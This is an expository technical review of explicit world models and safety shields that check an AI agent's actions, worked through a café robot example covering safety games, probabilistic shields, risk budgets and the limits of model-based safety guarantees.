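# Explicit world models and capability models for judging which actions of an AI agent are safe

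## Agents, policies and models: the background

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that operates a web browser. The people who build or use such agents want to know whether an action is safe before it happens. One way to find out is to consult an explicit model of the agent or its surroundings. Such a model is stored separately from the agent's decision rule, and a person or program can query, check and correct it independently. A world model describes the agent's surroundings and gives the situations that can follow from each action. A capability model describes the agent itself and lists what it can bring about, under which conditions and with which possible results. Planning researchers have written world models by hand since about 1970. Machine-learning researchers now also train neural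 networks on recorded experience to predict what can follow from an action.

### States, actions, transitions and policies

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, including everything that affects what happens next. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. Its definition in *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) starts with a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function T. The value T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for any state and action these probabilities add up to 1. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. The full definition also includes a reward, which is a number the agent tries to accumulate, and a set of terminal states, where the process stops. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Real robots often don't, and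 extensions of the model handle that case.

A policy specifies what the agent will do in each state, but not what would follow. The transition function specifies the consequences, even for actions that this agent never takes. Judging whether an action is safe requires the transition function, or at least an approximation to it, and a world model is such an approximation. A world model need not contain probabilities, since planners also work with models that list an action's possible outcomes without specifying how likely they are.

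An agent can use a world model directly to choose its actions. For each available action, it predicts the states that may follow, then the states that may follow those, and picks the action with the best predicted futures. This approach is called model-based in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. A model-free agent instead learns a policy that maps situations straight to actions, by trying actions and adjusting the policy according to the reward it receives. It may behave very well, but it computes no forecast of future states that anyone could inspect.

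*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) points out that a separate model of how the environment evolves does not depend on a particular task, so an agent can keep it when the goal changes, while a policy trained purely on reward has to be retrained from scratch. The separate model is also useful when safety rules change. If a café owner thinks of a new prohibition after the robot has learned its job, someone can use the existing model to check the robot's actions against the prohibition, provided the model tracks the facts the prohibition mentions.

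Agents also differ in how much access they have to the transition function. The planning survey by Chen and colleagues describes five levels. At the first, the agent has a single run without resets and sees only what happens to it. At the second, the world resets after each episode. At the third, the agent has a simulator and can sample outcomes for any state and action. At the fourth, it has the exact probabilities, and at the fifth, it has them in a structured form that it can reason about. The step from samples to exact probabilities matters most here, because a simulator that produces one outcome per run will show a rare accident only if someone runs it often enough. A list of all outcomes includes the accident from the start, provided that whoever wrote the list thought of it.

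### Explicit is not the same as readable

The literature on world models conflates two distinctions. The first is between explicit models, which can be queried by themselves, and implicit ones, which cannot. The second is between symbolic models, which a person can read because they are written in named facts, rules or program code, and neural ones, whose content is a large array of numbers.

Oh uses the first question to separate explicit from implicit world models. An explicit model exposes a dynamics function that one can run forward, so a neural network trained to predict the next state counts as explicit even if its internal states mean nothing to a human reader. In *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead call hand-programmed simulators explicit and learned models, often neural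 networks, implicit. The same neural simulator is therefore explicit in Oh's terminology and implicit in theirs.

*A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, uses "implicit" in another sense. It applies "implicit world modeling" to systems that map sensory input directly to actions, including vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce robot movements. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) classifies vision-language-action models as primarily policies, and reserves "learned simulator" for a world model with an interface through which one can repeatedly generate imagined futures. This second usage is better for questions of safety because a person can test whether a system has an interface that accepts a state and an action and returns a forecast. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) likewise separates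 what a model does from how it represents its knowledge, whether as pixels, compressed vectors, or objects and relations. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that papers can report strong progress under one meaning of "world model" yet not be comparable with papers that use another.

With the two questions kept apart there are four cases, and each of them occurs.

| | A person can read it | A person cannot read it |
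|---|---|---|
| Explicit: one can query the model by itself | A list of actions with their conditions and results; a simulator in program code | A neural network that predicts the next state or the next video frames |
| Implicit: there is no separate model to query | A hand-written list of if-then rules for acting | A neural policy from camera images to movements |

An example from the lower left cell is the rule "if there is a can on the table and the arm is empty, pick up the can". Anyone can read this rule. Its author evidently believed that picking up a can puts it in the robot's hand, but the rule doesn't state that belief, and nobody can use it to predict what happens when the grip fails.

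The upper right cell holds the neural simulator, which is explicit but not readable. A person can give it any state and action and get a forecast, but can't look inside and see that it has never learned about batteries. *TACIT* (2026), a study of a maze-solving network, describes the internal representations of models that compress observations into vectors as opaque without extensive probing, and for that reason uses images throughout. Images help a person see what a network predicts, but they don't show the regularity that produced the prediction, so the person still has to test case by case.

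A neural policy may contain something like a world model in its internal states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose criteria for deciding whether it does. Roughly, the network's computation must pass through a simplified state of the world, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and this must not be a trivial consequence of the data or the task. The criteria cover the representation of states, and the paper leaves the effects of actions to future work. A network could therefore meet all the criteria without giving an outsider any way to ask what would happen if the vacuum cleaner turned left.

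A robot may contain a world model that no component uses when the robot acts. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a planner searches over predicted futures from systems in which the prediction is hidden inside the policy or was used only as an extra training signal. A safety check can use the prediction only if the system exposes it.

### Describing actions by preconditions and effects

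The oldest explicit models still in use are symbolic and go back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planning program for a robot that pushed boxes between rooms. In *STRIPS*, a technical note that came out a year before the published paper, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) wrote that the designer of such a robot must first decide how to represent the world. They used a set of logical statements about where the robot and the objects are. They described each action, or "operator", by its name, its preconditions and its effects. The preconditions must hold for the action to be possible. The effects consist of an add list of statements that become true and a delete list of statements that are no longer true or may no longer be.

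(The vocabulary has shifted since. When Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, write "world model" they mean the set of statements that describes one state. In current usage the world model is mainly the operators, since these determine how one state leads to another.)

In set notation the scheme fits on one line. Treat a state s as the set of facts that are true in it, and every other fact as false. An action a is applicable if its preconditions are all in s, and the new state is

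s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, s without the deleted facts and with the added ones. A robot at the counter that moves to the red table loses the fact "robot at counter" and gains "robot at red table".

Everything that neither list mentions stays as it was. STRIPS used this convention to address the frame problem, the difficulty of representing in a logical system that most actions leave most things unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for the relations that each action left undisturbed, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes's convention made those axioms unnecessary, which saves a great deal of work, but it has a drawback for safety. If a modeler forgets that an action can drain the battery, the model predicts that the battery will still be charged instead of treating its charge as unknown.

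Each STRIPS operator has one outcome. Planning researchers standardised and extended the notation in 1998 as PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and *PPDDL1.0* (Younes and Littman, 2004) added probabilistic effects. PPDDL was the input language for the probabilistic track of the 2004 International Planning Competition. An effect in PPDDL can be a list of alternatives, each with a probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) explains that every such description defines a Markov decision process. The preconditions and effects of an action determine the probability of moving from any state to any other, so a PPDDL file is a compact, readable way to write a transition function.

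PPDDL lets an author omit the outcome in which nothing happens, and it assigns any missing probability to "no change". If an author writes down only a 0.7 chance of success, the model therefore implies that the other 0.3 is harmless, whether or not the author meant that. The model also makes no prediction for an action whose precondition fails, because Younes and colleagues treat applying such an action as an error. A physical robot can still attempt the movement, with effects that the model doesn't cover.

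### The café robot

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) uses a small example that helps explain what follows. A robot in a simulated café moves between the counter and the tables, picking up and putting down items such as plates and soda cans. The simulator uses continuous numbers to describe the position and orientation of every object. Verma and colleagues translate these numbers into five kinds of named fact: the robot is at a location, an item is at a location, the robot is holding an item, its arm is empty, and it has charge.

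Its action pick-item takes a location and an item. The preconditions are that the arm is empty, the robot has charge, and the robot and the item are both at that location. If these hold, the action has one of three outcomes.

| Probability | What happens | Facts that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | The robot picks up the item | It now holds the item; its arm is no longer empty; the item is no longer at the location |
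| 0.2 | The robot loses its charge | It no longer has charge |
| 0.1 | Nothing | None |

Suppose the robot stands at the red table with a soda can in front of it. In the second outcome, the robot loses its charge, but it is still at the red table, the can is still there and the arm is still empty, because the effect mentions none of these. Without charge the robot cannot drive away, since Verma and colleagues list charge among the preconditions in an example about the robot's ability to move.

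One description of pick-item covers every location and every item. With three locations and four items, the five kinds of fact yield 21 separate statements. These allow about two million combinations of true and false, most of them impossible (for example, the robot cannot be in two places at once). A person can't read a table of that size, but can read pick-item in a minute. However, the description leaves out some detail. "Has charge" is either true or false, so a full battery and one at two percent are the same state, and the figure of 0.2 applies to both.

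The description so far gives the chance that the robot runs out of charge at the red table, but not whether that outcome is acceptable. A separate statement, called a safety specification, defines what is acceptable. For illustration, suppose that the robot has a charging dock, which the original example does not include, and that a rule forbids it from being without charge anywhere else. In terms of the named facts, "has charge" or "robot at dock" must be true at every moment. Picking up the can at the red table then has a 0.2 chance of breaking this rule immediately. Picking up a can at the dock has no chance of breaking it at that step, even though the action is the same. Whether a 0.2 chance makes an action unsafe, and how to count dangers several steps ahead, depends on how one defines a safe action.

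### The designer and the observer

Two people may want to ask whether the robot should pick up the can. One is the designer, who decides what goes into the robot. She can write the description of pick-item, store it in the robot and have the robot consult it before every move, or she can add a separate component between the policy and the motors to consult it. If the description is wrong, she can correct it without retraining anything.

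Verma and colleagues imagine an elderly couple with a household robot that adapts to their home, and ask how the couple would find out what it can do, under what conditions, and what their commands would cause. The couple can see that the robot has a command called pick-item, but they can't learn from the name how the command involves the battery. The robot's policy is a black box to them, meaning that they can watch its choices but cannot read its workings. Any model they consult therefore has to come from outside the policy, such as from a program that asks the robot well-chosen questions and records what it does.

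In practice the roles of designer and observer overlap, because a designer who has trained a policy by trial and error cannot read it either. Verma and colleagues observe that even experts now find it hard to establish what their systems can and cannot do. But the two start from different evidence. A designer's model records what she believes about picking things up, including dangers she has worked out but never seen. An observer's model rests on trials, which can mislead by chance. If each attempt at pick-item has a 0.2 chance of losing the charge, someone who watches ten attempts, each from a charged state, has about an 11 percent chance of never seeing the loss. If an accident has a probability of 0.01 per attempt, the chance of not seeing it in a hundred attempts is more than a third.

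## What it means for an action to be safe according to a model

The rule that the café robot must not be without charge away from its dock divides its states into forbidden and allowed ones. An action can be unsafe even if, according to the world model, every state that can immediately follow it is allowed, because every route out of one of those states may lead to a forbidden one. If the robot checks only one step ahead, it may have no better action left by the time one fails the check.

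### Dead ends

Suppose the café has a terrace one step below the main floor. The robot can roll down the step but can't climb back up, and the path round the building to the dock takes more charge than its battery holds. The table lists six states. The last one, "flat", is forbidden because the robot has run out of charge away from the dock.

| State | What the robot can do, and what may follow | Result of the computation below |
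|---|---|---|
| Dock | Wait → dock; drive out → counter | Stays |
| Counter | Drive home → dock; drive on → red table; roll down the kerb → terrace | Stays |
| Red table | Take the main aisle → counter; squeeze past the open door → counter or terrace | Stays |
| Terrace | Take the path → path; wait → flat | Removed in round 2 |
| Path | Go on → flat; turn back → flat | Removed in round 1 |
| Flat | Nothing | Forbidden from the start |

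A robot at the counter that looks only one step ahead may roll down to the terrace and then take the path, since each is allowed. On the path, both of its actions lead to the forbidden state "flat". The terrace and the path are dead ends, meaning allowed states from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding a forbidden state, however it acts.

A backward computation finds the dead ends in advance. Start with the set W₀ of all allowed states. In each round, remove every state that has no action whose possible results all lie in the current set. If Post(s, a) stands for the states that can follow action a in state s, the rule is

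Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ for some action a}.

The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. Round 1 removes the path, because both actions there lead to "flat". Round 2 removes the terrace, which survived round 1 because the path was still in the set when that round began. In round 3, the counter still leads to the dock and the red table, and the red table still has the main aisle, so round 3 removes nothing. The final set W contains the dock, the counter and the red table.

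An action is safe, according to the model, if every state that can follow it lies in W. Each state in W has at least one such action, so a robot that starts in W and takes only safe actions always has another safe action available and never reaches a forbidden state. No policy can guarantee this from a state outside W. Rolling down the kerb is therefore unsafe, and so is squeezing past the open door, even if the robot nearly always ends up at the counter. The definition doesn't require the robot to do anything useful, so a robot that waits at the dock for ever satisfies it.

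In one of the simulated systems that Verma and colleagues studied, a driver agent moves a vehicle between locations, and any move can cause a flat tyre. Some locations offer a tyre change, which always works. A flat tyre there only delays the agent, but anywhere else it leaves the agent stuck, so the safety of a move depends on whether its destination offers a tyre change.

The computation counts both possible results of the open door, however unlikely either may be, and treats the choice between them as if an opponent made it. Computer scientists call this a safety game and call W the winning region. The "opponent" may be a customer who bumps into the robot or a process that nobody understands, so it need not be hostile. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, suggest treating people this way.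 They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. A model can instead list possible behaviours, and the check must then succeed for each of them.

Some rules apply to a sequence of events rather than a single state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, it must keep that setting for at least three seconds. To handle this rule, one adds to the state how long the valve has held its setting, then runs the same backward computation. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second and may not flow out at all, so opening the valve can add up to 6 litres before the controller may close it again. The computation therefore rules out opening the valve when the level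 is above 93 litres.

### Thresholds and horizons

By this strict definition, picking up a can at the red table is never safe, because losing the charge is among the listed outcomes. The robot would have to leave every can where it is. For the robot to do any work, someone has to accept some risk, and the model then has to include probabilities.

Let rₕ(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a forbidden state within h steps from s, if the robot acts as cautiously as it can. For a forbidden state this is always 1. For any other state r₀(s) = 0, and

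rₕ(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · rₕ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and T is the transition function. The risk of a particular action a is the same sum without the minimum. The action is safe at threshold λ and horizon h if its risk is at most λ. With λ = 0 and no limit on the horizon, this gives the strict definition again.

Whether an action counts as safe depends on the horizon as well as the threshold. With a horizon of one or two steps, rolling down the kerb has a risk of 0, because the robot can still be on the path at the end of the horizon. With a horizon of three steps, the risk is 1. If squeezing past the door leads to the terrace with probability 0.05, its risk likewise rises from 0 to 0.05 when the horizon reaches three steps.

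A very long horizon can make risk useless for comparing actions. If every hour of work carries even a small unavoidable chance of a breakdown, the probability of a breakdown over an unlimited future is 1 whatever the robot does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) gives this as a reason for using a finite horizon, and adds that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows.

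The modeler may know only a range for each probability, a case between known probabilities and an unrestricted opponent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) handles this case by letting an adversary pick the probabilities from a permitted set. The formula then takes the minimum over actions of the maximum over those sets. If the café owner knew only that an attempt drains the battery with a probability between 0.15 and 0.3, the check would use 0.3, and a limit of 0.25 would rule out even one attempt.

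### The café robot's risk

In the example, the probability of losing the charge in one attempt at pick-item is exactly 0.2. Suppose that driving and putting things down carry no risk, and that the robot keeps trying until it either holds the can or has lost its charge. With probability 0.1 nothing happens and the robot tries again, so the total risk x satisfies x = 0.2 + 0.1x, which gives x = 2/9. The robot brings back one can with probability 7/9 and two cans with probability (7/9)² = 49/81.

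| Plan | Chance of losing the charge away from the dock |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.2 |
| Retry until the attempt succeeds or the charge is lost | 2/9, about 0.22 |
| Fetch two items in this way | 32/81, about 0.40 |
| Fetch ten items in this way | about 0.92 |

Suppose the owner sets a limit of 0.25 and the robot applies it to each attempt. Every attempt passes because its risk is 0.2, and so does fetching one item, counting retries. But the plan to fetch two items has a risk of 0.40, which is over the limit, and a robot that fetches ten items will almost certainly strand itself even though every action passed the check. Returning to the dock between items doesn't help, because the model doesn't include the battery's charge level.

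The gap arises because the formula for an action's risk assumes that the robot behaves as cautiously as possible afterwards, which here means taking the can home and staying there. If the robot goes back for another can, the check starts again from a risk of zero. A limit of 0.25 therefore means little until someone specifies whether it applies to each attempt, each item or a whole day's work.

### Shields

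A shield is a component that computes the safe actions from a model and blocks or replaces the others. Alshiekh and colleagues designed theirs for reinforcement learning, where an agent would otherwise learn which actions cause accidents by trying them. A shield has to plan ahead because some accidents can only be prevented early. In their example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before anyone could detect that it is falling.

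The builder of the shield supplies a safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. The specification is an automaton, a simple machine that reads the sequence of observations and actions and enters an error state when a rule has been broken. The model must allow everything the real environment can do but may leave out whatever is irrelevant to safety. A program combines the two into a game, runs the backward computation and stores the result. The program doesn't require information about the reward or how the agent learns.

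Alshiekh and colleagues put the shield in one of two places. A preemptive shield sits in front of the agent, where at each step it receives a simplified description of the current state and gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield sits between the agent and the environment. The agent chooses any action, and the shield passes it on if it is safe or replaces it with a safe one if it isn't. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

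A post-posed shield works with a trained policy that nobody can interpret. If the shield is also used during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn from an action that the shield replaced. She can penalize the action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

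The construction gives two guarantees. The first, correctness, is that the agent never violates the specification as long as the environment stays within the coarse model. The second, minimal interference, is that the shield blocks an action only if the model contains some course of events in which the agent could no longer prevent a violation. A coarser model contains more such courses of events, so the shield blocks more actions. If the environment does something the model excludes, neither guarantee applies. In the water-tank construction, the shield then permits every action, because the game counts as won.

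The experiments were small. The program computed a shield in 2 seconds for a robot in a 9-by-9 grid with bombs, and in 0.6 seconds for a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots ended up with negative rewards. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must or may not surface, and barely changed the score. Shielding often sped up learning because the agent spent less time on disastrous actions.

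Jansen and colleagues extended the idea to environments that involve chance. Their program first observes the other agents, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, and estimates how likely each one is to turn each way. It uses these estimates to build a Markov decision process that contains only what matters for collisions. In one arena, this left about 10¹² states, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities from such a model, then calculates the risk of each move over the next ten steps, and the shield stores these risks in a table.

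The shield compares each action with the safest one available in the same state. For a number δ between 0 and 1, it allows action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action.

The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. It always allows at least one action, which matters when even the safest action is dangerous. But the rule can be too strict. The café robot at the red table can drive home at zero risk, so for any δ above 0 the rule blocks every attempt to pick up the can, whether the risk is 0.2 or one in a million.

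The shield clearly helped in training runs of 300 games, but less so as the arenas grew.

| Pac-Man arena | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield | Average score without shield | Average score with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

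Jansen and colleagues attribute the poor win rates against three or four ghosts to the ten-step horizon, which is too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled. Encirclement is a dead end, like the terrace. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 0.16 to 0.71.

They also warn that a series of individually permitted choices can still violate the specification with high probability, as happens with the café robot's second can. They consider a stricter shield that assumes the worst possible behaviour after each action, but note that it may leave the agent with no permitted action. In the café, with two cans on the tables, the worst plan available from the dock has a risk of 0.40, so the stricter shield with a limit of 0.25 would block every action, including waiting.

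### Keeping a whole run below a limit

Research in 2026 has concentrated on this gap between the risk of a step and the risk of a run. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that part of the gap can't be closed. Strict shields, which allow no risk, are both safe and maximally permissive, meaning that they never interfere with a policy that was already safe. But when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that is both.

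The proof needs only five states, and its example can be set in the café. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot to the left or the right room. Each room has one harmless action and one that is certain to drain the battery, and the limit on the risk of draining it is 0.5. A policy that drains the battery in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, while a policy that drains it in both has a risk of 1. If the shield prevents the draining action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy, but if it never steps in, it lets the unsafe policy through. The right decision depends on what the robot would have done in the other room, and the shield observes only the room the robot is in.

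Heck and colleagues therefore look for shields that restrict the agent as little as possible. One of their constructions starts from the strict shield and goes through a log of choices the agent has proposed. It permits a choice only if the riskiest policy that the shield would then allow stays below the limit. With a limit of 0.25, this procedure could admit the café robot's first attempt and then its retries, but it would reject the second can. An online version collects the log while the agent runs and updates the shield after each episode. Updating after every step would be faster, but Heck and colleagues show that it lets unsafe policies through.

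The shields were compared on small simulated tasks, including one in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. An agent trained only for reward reached the bad state with probability 0.479. A common type of probabilistic shield, which blocks an action if it adds more than a fixed amount of risk, did not change that figure even with a limit of 0.01, because it allowed every action. The online shield reduced the risk to about 0.01 while allowing 79 percent of the actions, but the strict shield allowed 77 percent with no risk at all. The gain was larger in a drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2, where the strict shield allowed 21 percent of the actions and the shield built from logs allowed 66 percent. All of this assumes that the probabilities in the model are exactly right.

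Hamel-De le Court and colleagues claim a seemingly opposite result, a shield that is sound (it admits only safe policies) and, under mild assumptions, optimal (it admits every safe policy). The definitions suggest that both results can hold because this shield receives more information. The agent carries a violation budget, the amount of risk it may still take, and before each action it must declare how it will divide the budget among the possible outcomes. In the coin-toss example, the robot would have to assign its whole budget to one room before the coin lands, so the shield would have the information about the other room that it lacks in the impossibility proof.

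The café robot starts with a budget of 0.25. An attempt at the first can uses 0.2 of it for the outcome in which the battery dies, which leaves 0.05 for the other two outcomes. To retry after a failed grip, the robot needs a budget of 2/9 in that outcome. A failed grip has a probability of 0.1, so this uses about 0.022. The remaining 0.028 goes to the outcome in which the robot gets the can. That outcome has a probability of 0.7, so the robot then has a budget of about 0.04. The shield therefore allows any number of retries at the first can but blocks an attempt at a second, which would need a budget of at least 0.2.

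In tests on three simulated environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated the probabilities from samples. Shields that treated the estimates as exact often missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate in number. Shields that allowed for the worst case met it but lowered the reward, and with very few samples no such shield could be built for one version of Pac-Man. Each safety rate comes from 15 evaluation games, averaged over three training runs. This is weak evidence for small differences, so the proof is stronger support here than the measurements.

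Other work tries to rely less on an explicit model. *ProSh* (2025) also tracks a risk budget but replaces the model with a learned estimate of future risk, called a critic. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) starts from shields that check only one or a few steps ahead and trains a critic to predict whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with the step-by-step shield, and the agent did its task equally well. A learned critic extends how far ahead the shield checks with little computation, but it reintroduces a component whose workings nobody can read.

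Shielding has also become easier to use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes the risk of every action in every state of a grid world and gives the agent a mask marking each action as allowed or not. On a slippery floor beside lava, shielded agents with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 learned to earn high reward early, with few accidents. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training.

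### Where the forbidden states come from

All these computations start with a set of forbidden states or sequences of events, which a person has to supply. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of supplying this set on eight levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The café examples in the table are added for illustration.

| Level | Safety specification | At the café, for example |
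|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The robot simply runs |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition and preference | Staff watch the robot and say whether they are comfortable with it |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets | "Don't get stranded and don't get in people's way" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to state | "Has charge" or "robot at dock" is always true |
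| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | Never carry a hot drink within a metre of a child, where a network decides who is a child |
| 5 | A specification made of parts that an AI system wrote and people audited in full | A book of service rules, drafted by an AI system and checked line by line |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, which take great effort to state | A formal definition of injury that covers burns, falls and allergic reactions |
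| 7 | A complete encoding of everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same encoding as everywhere else |

The rules in the shield experiments are at level 3. They concern water levels, collisions and batteries, and can be stated with a few logical symbols. At level 4, a verdict of "safe" starts to depend on a trained network. A proof that the robot never carries coffee past anyone the network labels as a child does not cover a child the network fails to recognise.

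A safety specification differs from a reward function, although a reward with an upper bound can serve as a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a specification can be fully satisfied, so that the system then has no reason to keep optimizing. A specification can also express things that rewards usually can't, such as what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

"Harm" is the word people most want to put into a specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues explain why it is hard to define formally. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the rule requires a very detailed world model. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but it is hard to extract beliefs reliably from a black box. The word is also vague, since people disagree about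 whether a given person has been harmed. A rule against causing harm also needs a formal definition of causation. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of both harm and causation, but neither is easy to formalise in general.

The café robot runs into these problems when the rule is about customers instead of batteries. If a customer trips over the robot while looking at his phone, it is unclear whether the robot harmed him. The model can't represent the question, because none of its five kinds of named fact covers customers. Someone would have to add facts about people and then choose a substitute for harm that is easier to define, such as a minimum distance from people or a maximum speed near occupied tables. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that narrow applications often allow such substitutes. For self-driving cars they mention rules about lawful driving, and for automated medical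 research a limit on how dangerous a molecule may be. A substitute can still miss cases, such as a robot that keeps its distance from everyone but blocks the fire exit.

The threshold also has to come from outside the model. The café owner can use the model to calculate that fetching two cans has a risk of 0.40, but not to decide whether 0.25 was the right limit. If the robot gets stranded, she has to take a short walk to the red table. Dalrymple and colleagues say that when the risk falls on the public, collective deliberation should ideally settle how much is acceptable.

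## World models, and when their verdicts hold in the real world

The guarantees described so far hold inside a model. The backward computation proves that a robot that takes only safe actions never reaches the state "flat" in a six-state table. A real robot's battery could still die on the terrace if the table differs from the café, and some differences matter much more than others.

### What a safety judgement needs from the model

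Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to predict what would happen in the world if the AI system produced a given output. The predictions must be detailed enough to decide whether the safety specification holds, and they should cover every future effect relevant to it. The model can leave out everything else. The café model doesn't need the menu, but it does need the battery's charge, because the rule mentions it, and whatever affects that charge. A modeler can tell from the rule that the charge must be included, but has to know the café to work out what affects it, such as the path round the building, which is too long for the battery.

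A world model that is good enough for a robot's task may still be too poor for judging which actions are safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of failures, attacks and defences, points out that two histories can lead to the same reward forecast but differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. A robot may be equally likely to grip a can whether its battery is full or nearly empty. Training a model to predict successful grips would then not teach it to distinguish the two battery levels.

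### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose that attempts at pick-item make up 5 percent of the café robot's actions, that each has a 0.2 chance of draining the battery, and that nothing else drains it. The battery then dies in 1 percent of all actions. A model that omits this outcome is right about the battery 99 percent of the time, but the robot is stranded every time the model is wrong.

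More refined averages have the same weakness. Verma and colleagues measure how far a learned model M is from the true transition probabilities T′ by

δ = (1/|D|) Σ |P_T′(s′ | s, c) − P_M(s′ | s, c)|,

where the sum runs over a test set D of recorded transitions and c is the robot's command. A value of 0 is a perfect match. Take a model of pick-item that drops the drained battery and adds its 0.2 to "nothing happens". If the test transitions reflect how often each outcome occurs, this model's distance is 0.06 on pick-item alone. If it is perfect on everything else, its distance on the robot's whole working day is 0.003. Verma and colleagues don't rely on this number alone, and also define correctness by which transitions a model allows.

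The test data can hide the problem too. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures and rare faults may never appear in a fixed training set, and a test set from the same source will probably lack them as well. Planning with the model makes this worse because, as Wang and colleagues note, optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a model wrongly lists one route through the café as free of risk, a planner looking for low-risk routes will tend to pick that one. The model is therefore less accurate on the actions the planner chooses than its accuracy on past behavior suggests.

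### Over-approximation and under-approximation

The direction of a model's errors matters for safety. Let Real(s, a) be the set of states that can really follow action a in state s, and Post(s, a) the set that the model lists. The model is an over-approximation if Real(s, a) ⊆ Post(s, a) for every state and action. It then includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. The model is an under-approximation if Post(s, a) ⊆ Real(s, a) for every state and action. Everything it lists can then happen, but it may leave out other possible outcomes.

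When the robot moves from the red table, it may arrive either at the counter, which is fine, or on the terrace, which is a dead end.

| What can really follow | What the model lists | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter or terrace | Counter only | Safe | Wrong: the robot may be stranded (under-approximation) |
| Counter only | Counter or terrace | Unsafe | Wrong: the robot avoids a harmless route (over-approximation) |
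| Counter or terrace | Counter or terrace | Unsafe | Right |

If a model over-approximates the world, meaning that it lists every result an action can really have, then its verdict "no forbidden state is reachable" also holds in the world. Let W be the set of states from which, according to the model, the robot can be sure of avoiding forbidden ones. If the robot is in W and takes an action whose listed results are all in W, it stays in W, because the real result is one of those listed. The same argument applies to its next step. The argument fails for an under-approximation, because the real result may be missing from the list.

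If an under-approximation lists a forbidden state as a possible result of an action, the action can really lead to that state. The model may omit other real outcomes, so it can show that an action is unsafe but not that it is safe. Many learned models omit some real outcomes and also include some impossible ones, so neither verdict is guaranteed to hold in the real world.

The proof assumes that the robot's actual situation matches the state in the model, which can be hard to ensure. In the café model, "has charge" covers both a full battery and one at two percent. An over-approximation must include everything that can happen at any battery level the label covers. If a nearly empty battery can die on the way to the counter, the description of driving must include that outcome even for a robot that has just left the dock, so no drive would be safe under the strict definition. Splitting "has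 charge" into several levels fixes this but adds more states to check.

Listing more outcomes for each action makes the model more cautious, but listing more actions makes it less cautious, because each action may offer another way to safety. The red table counted as safe because the robot could always take the main aisle home. If a delivery of chairs blocks the aisle, the robot can't leave that way, and W is too large. To allow for this, the model has to include "the robot stays where it is" among the possible outcomes of taking the aisle.

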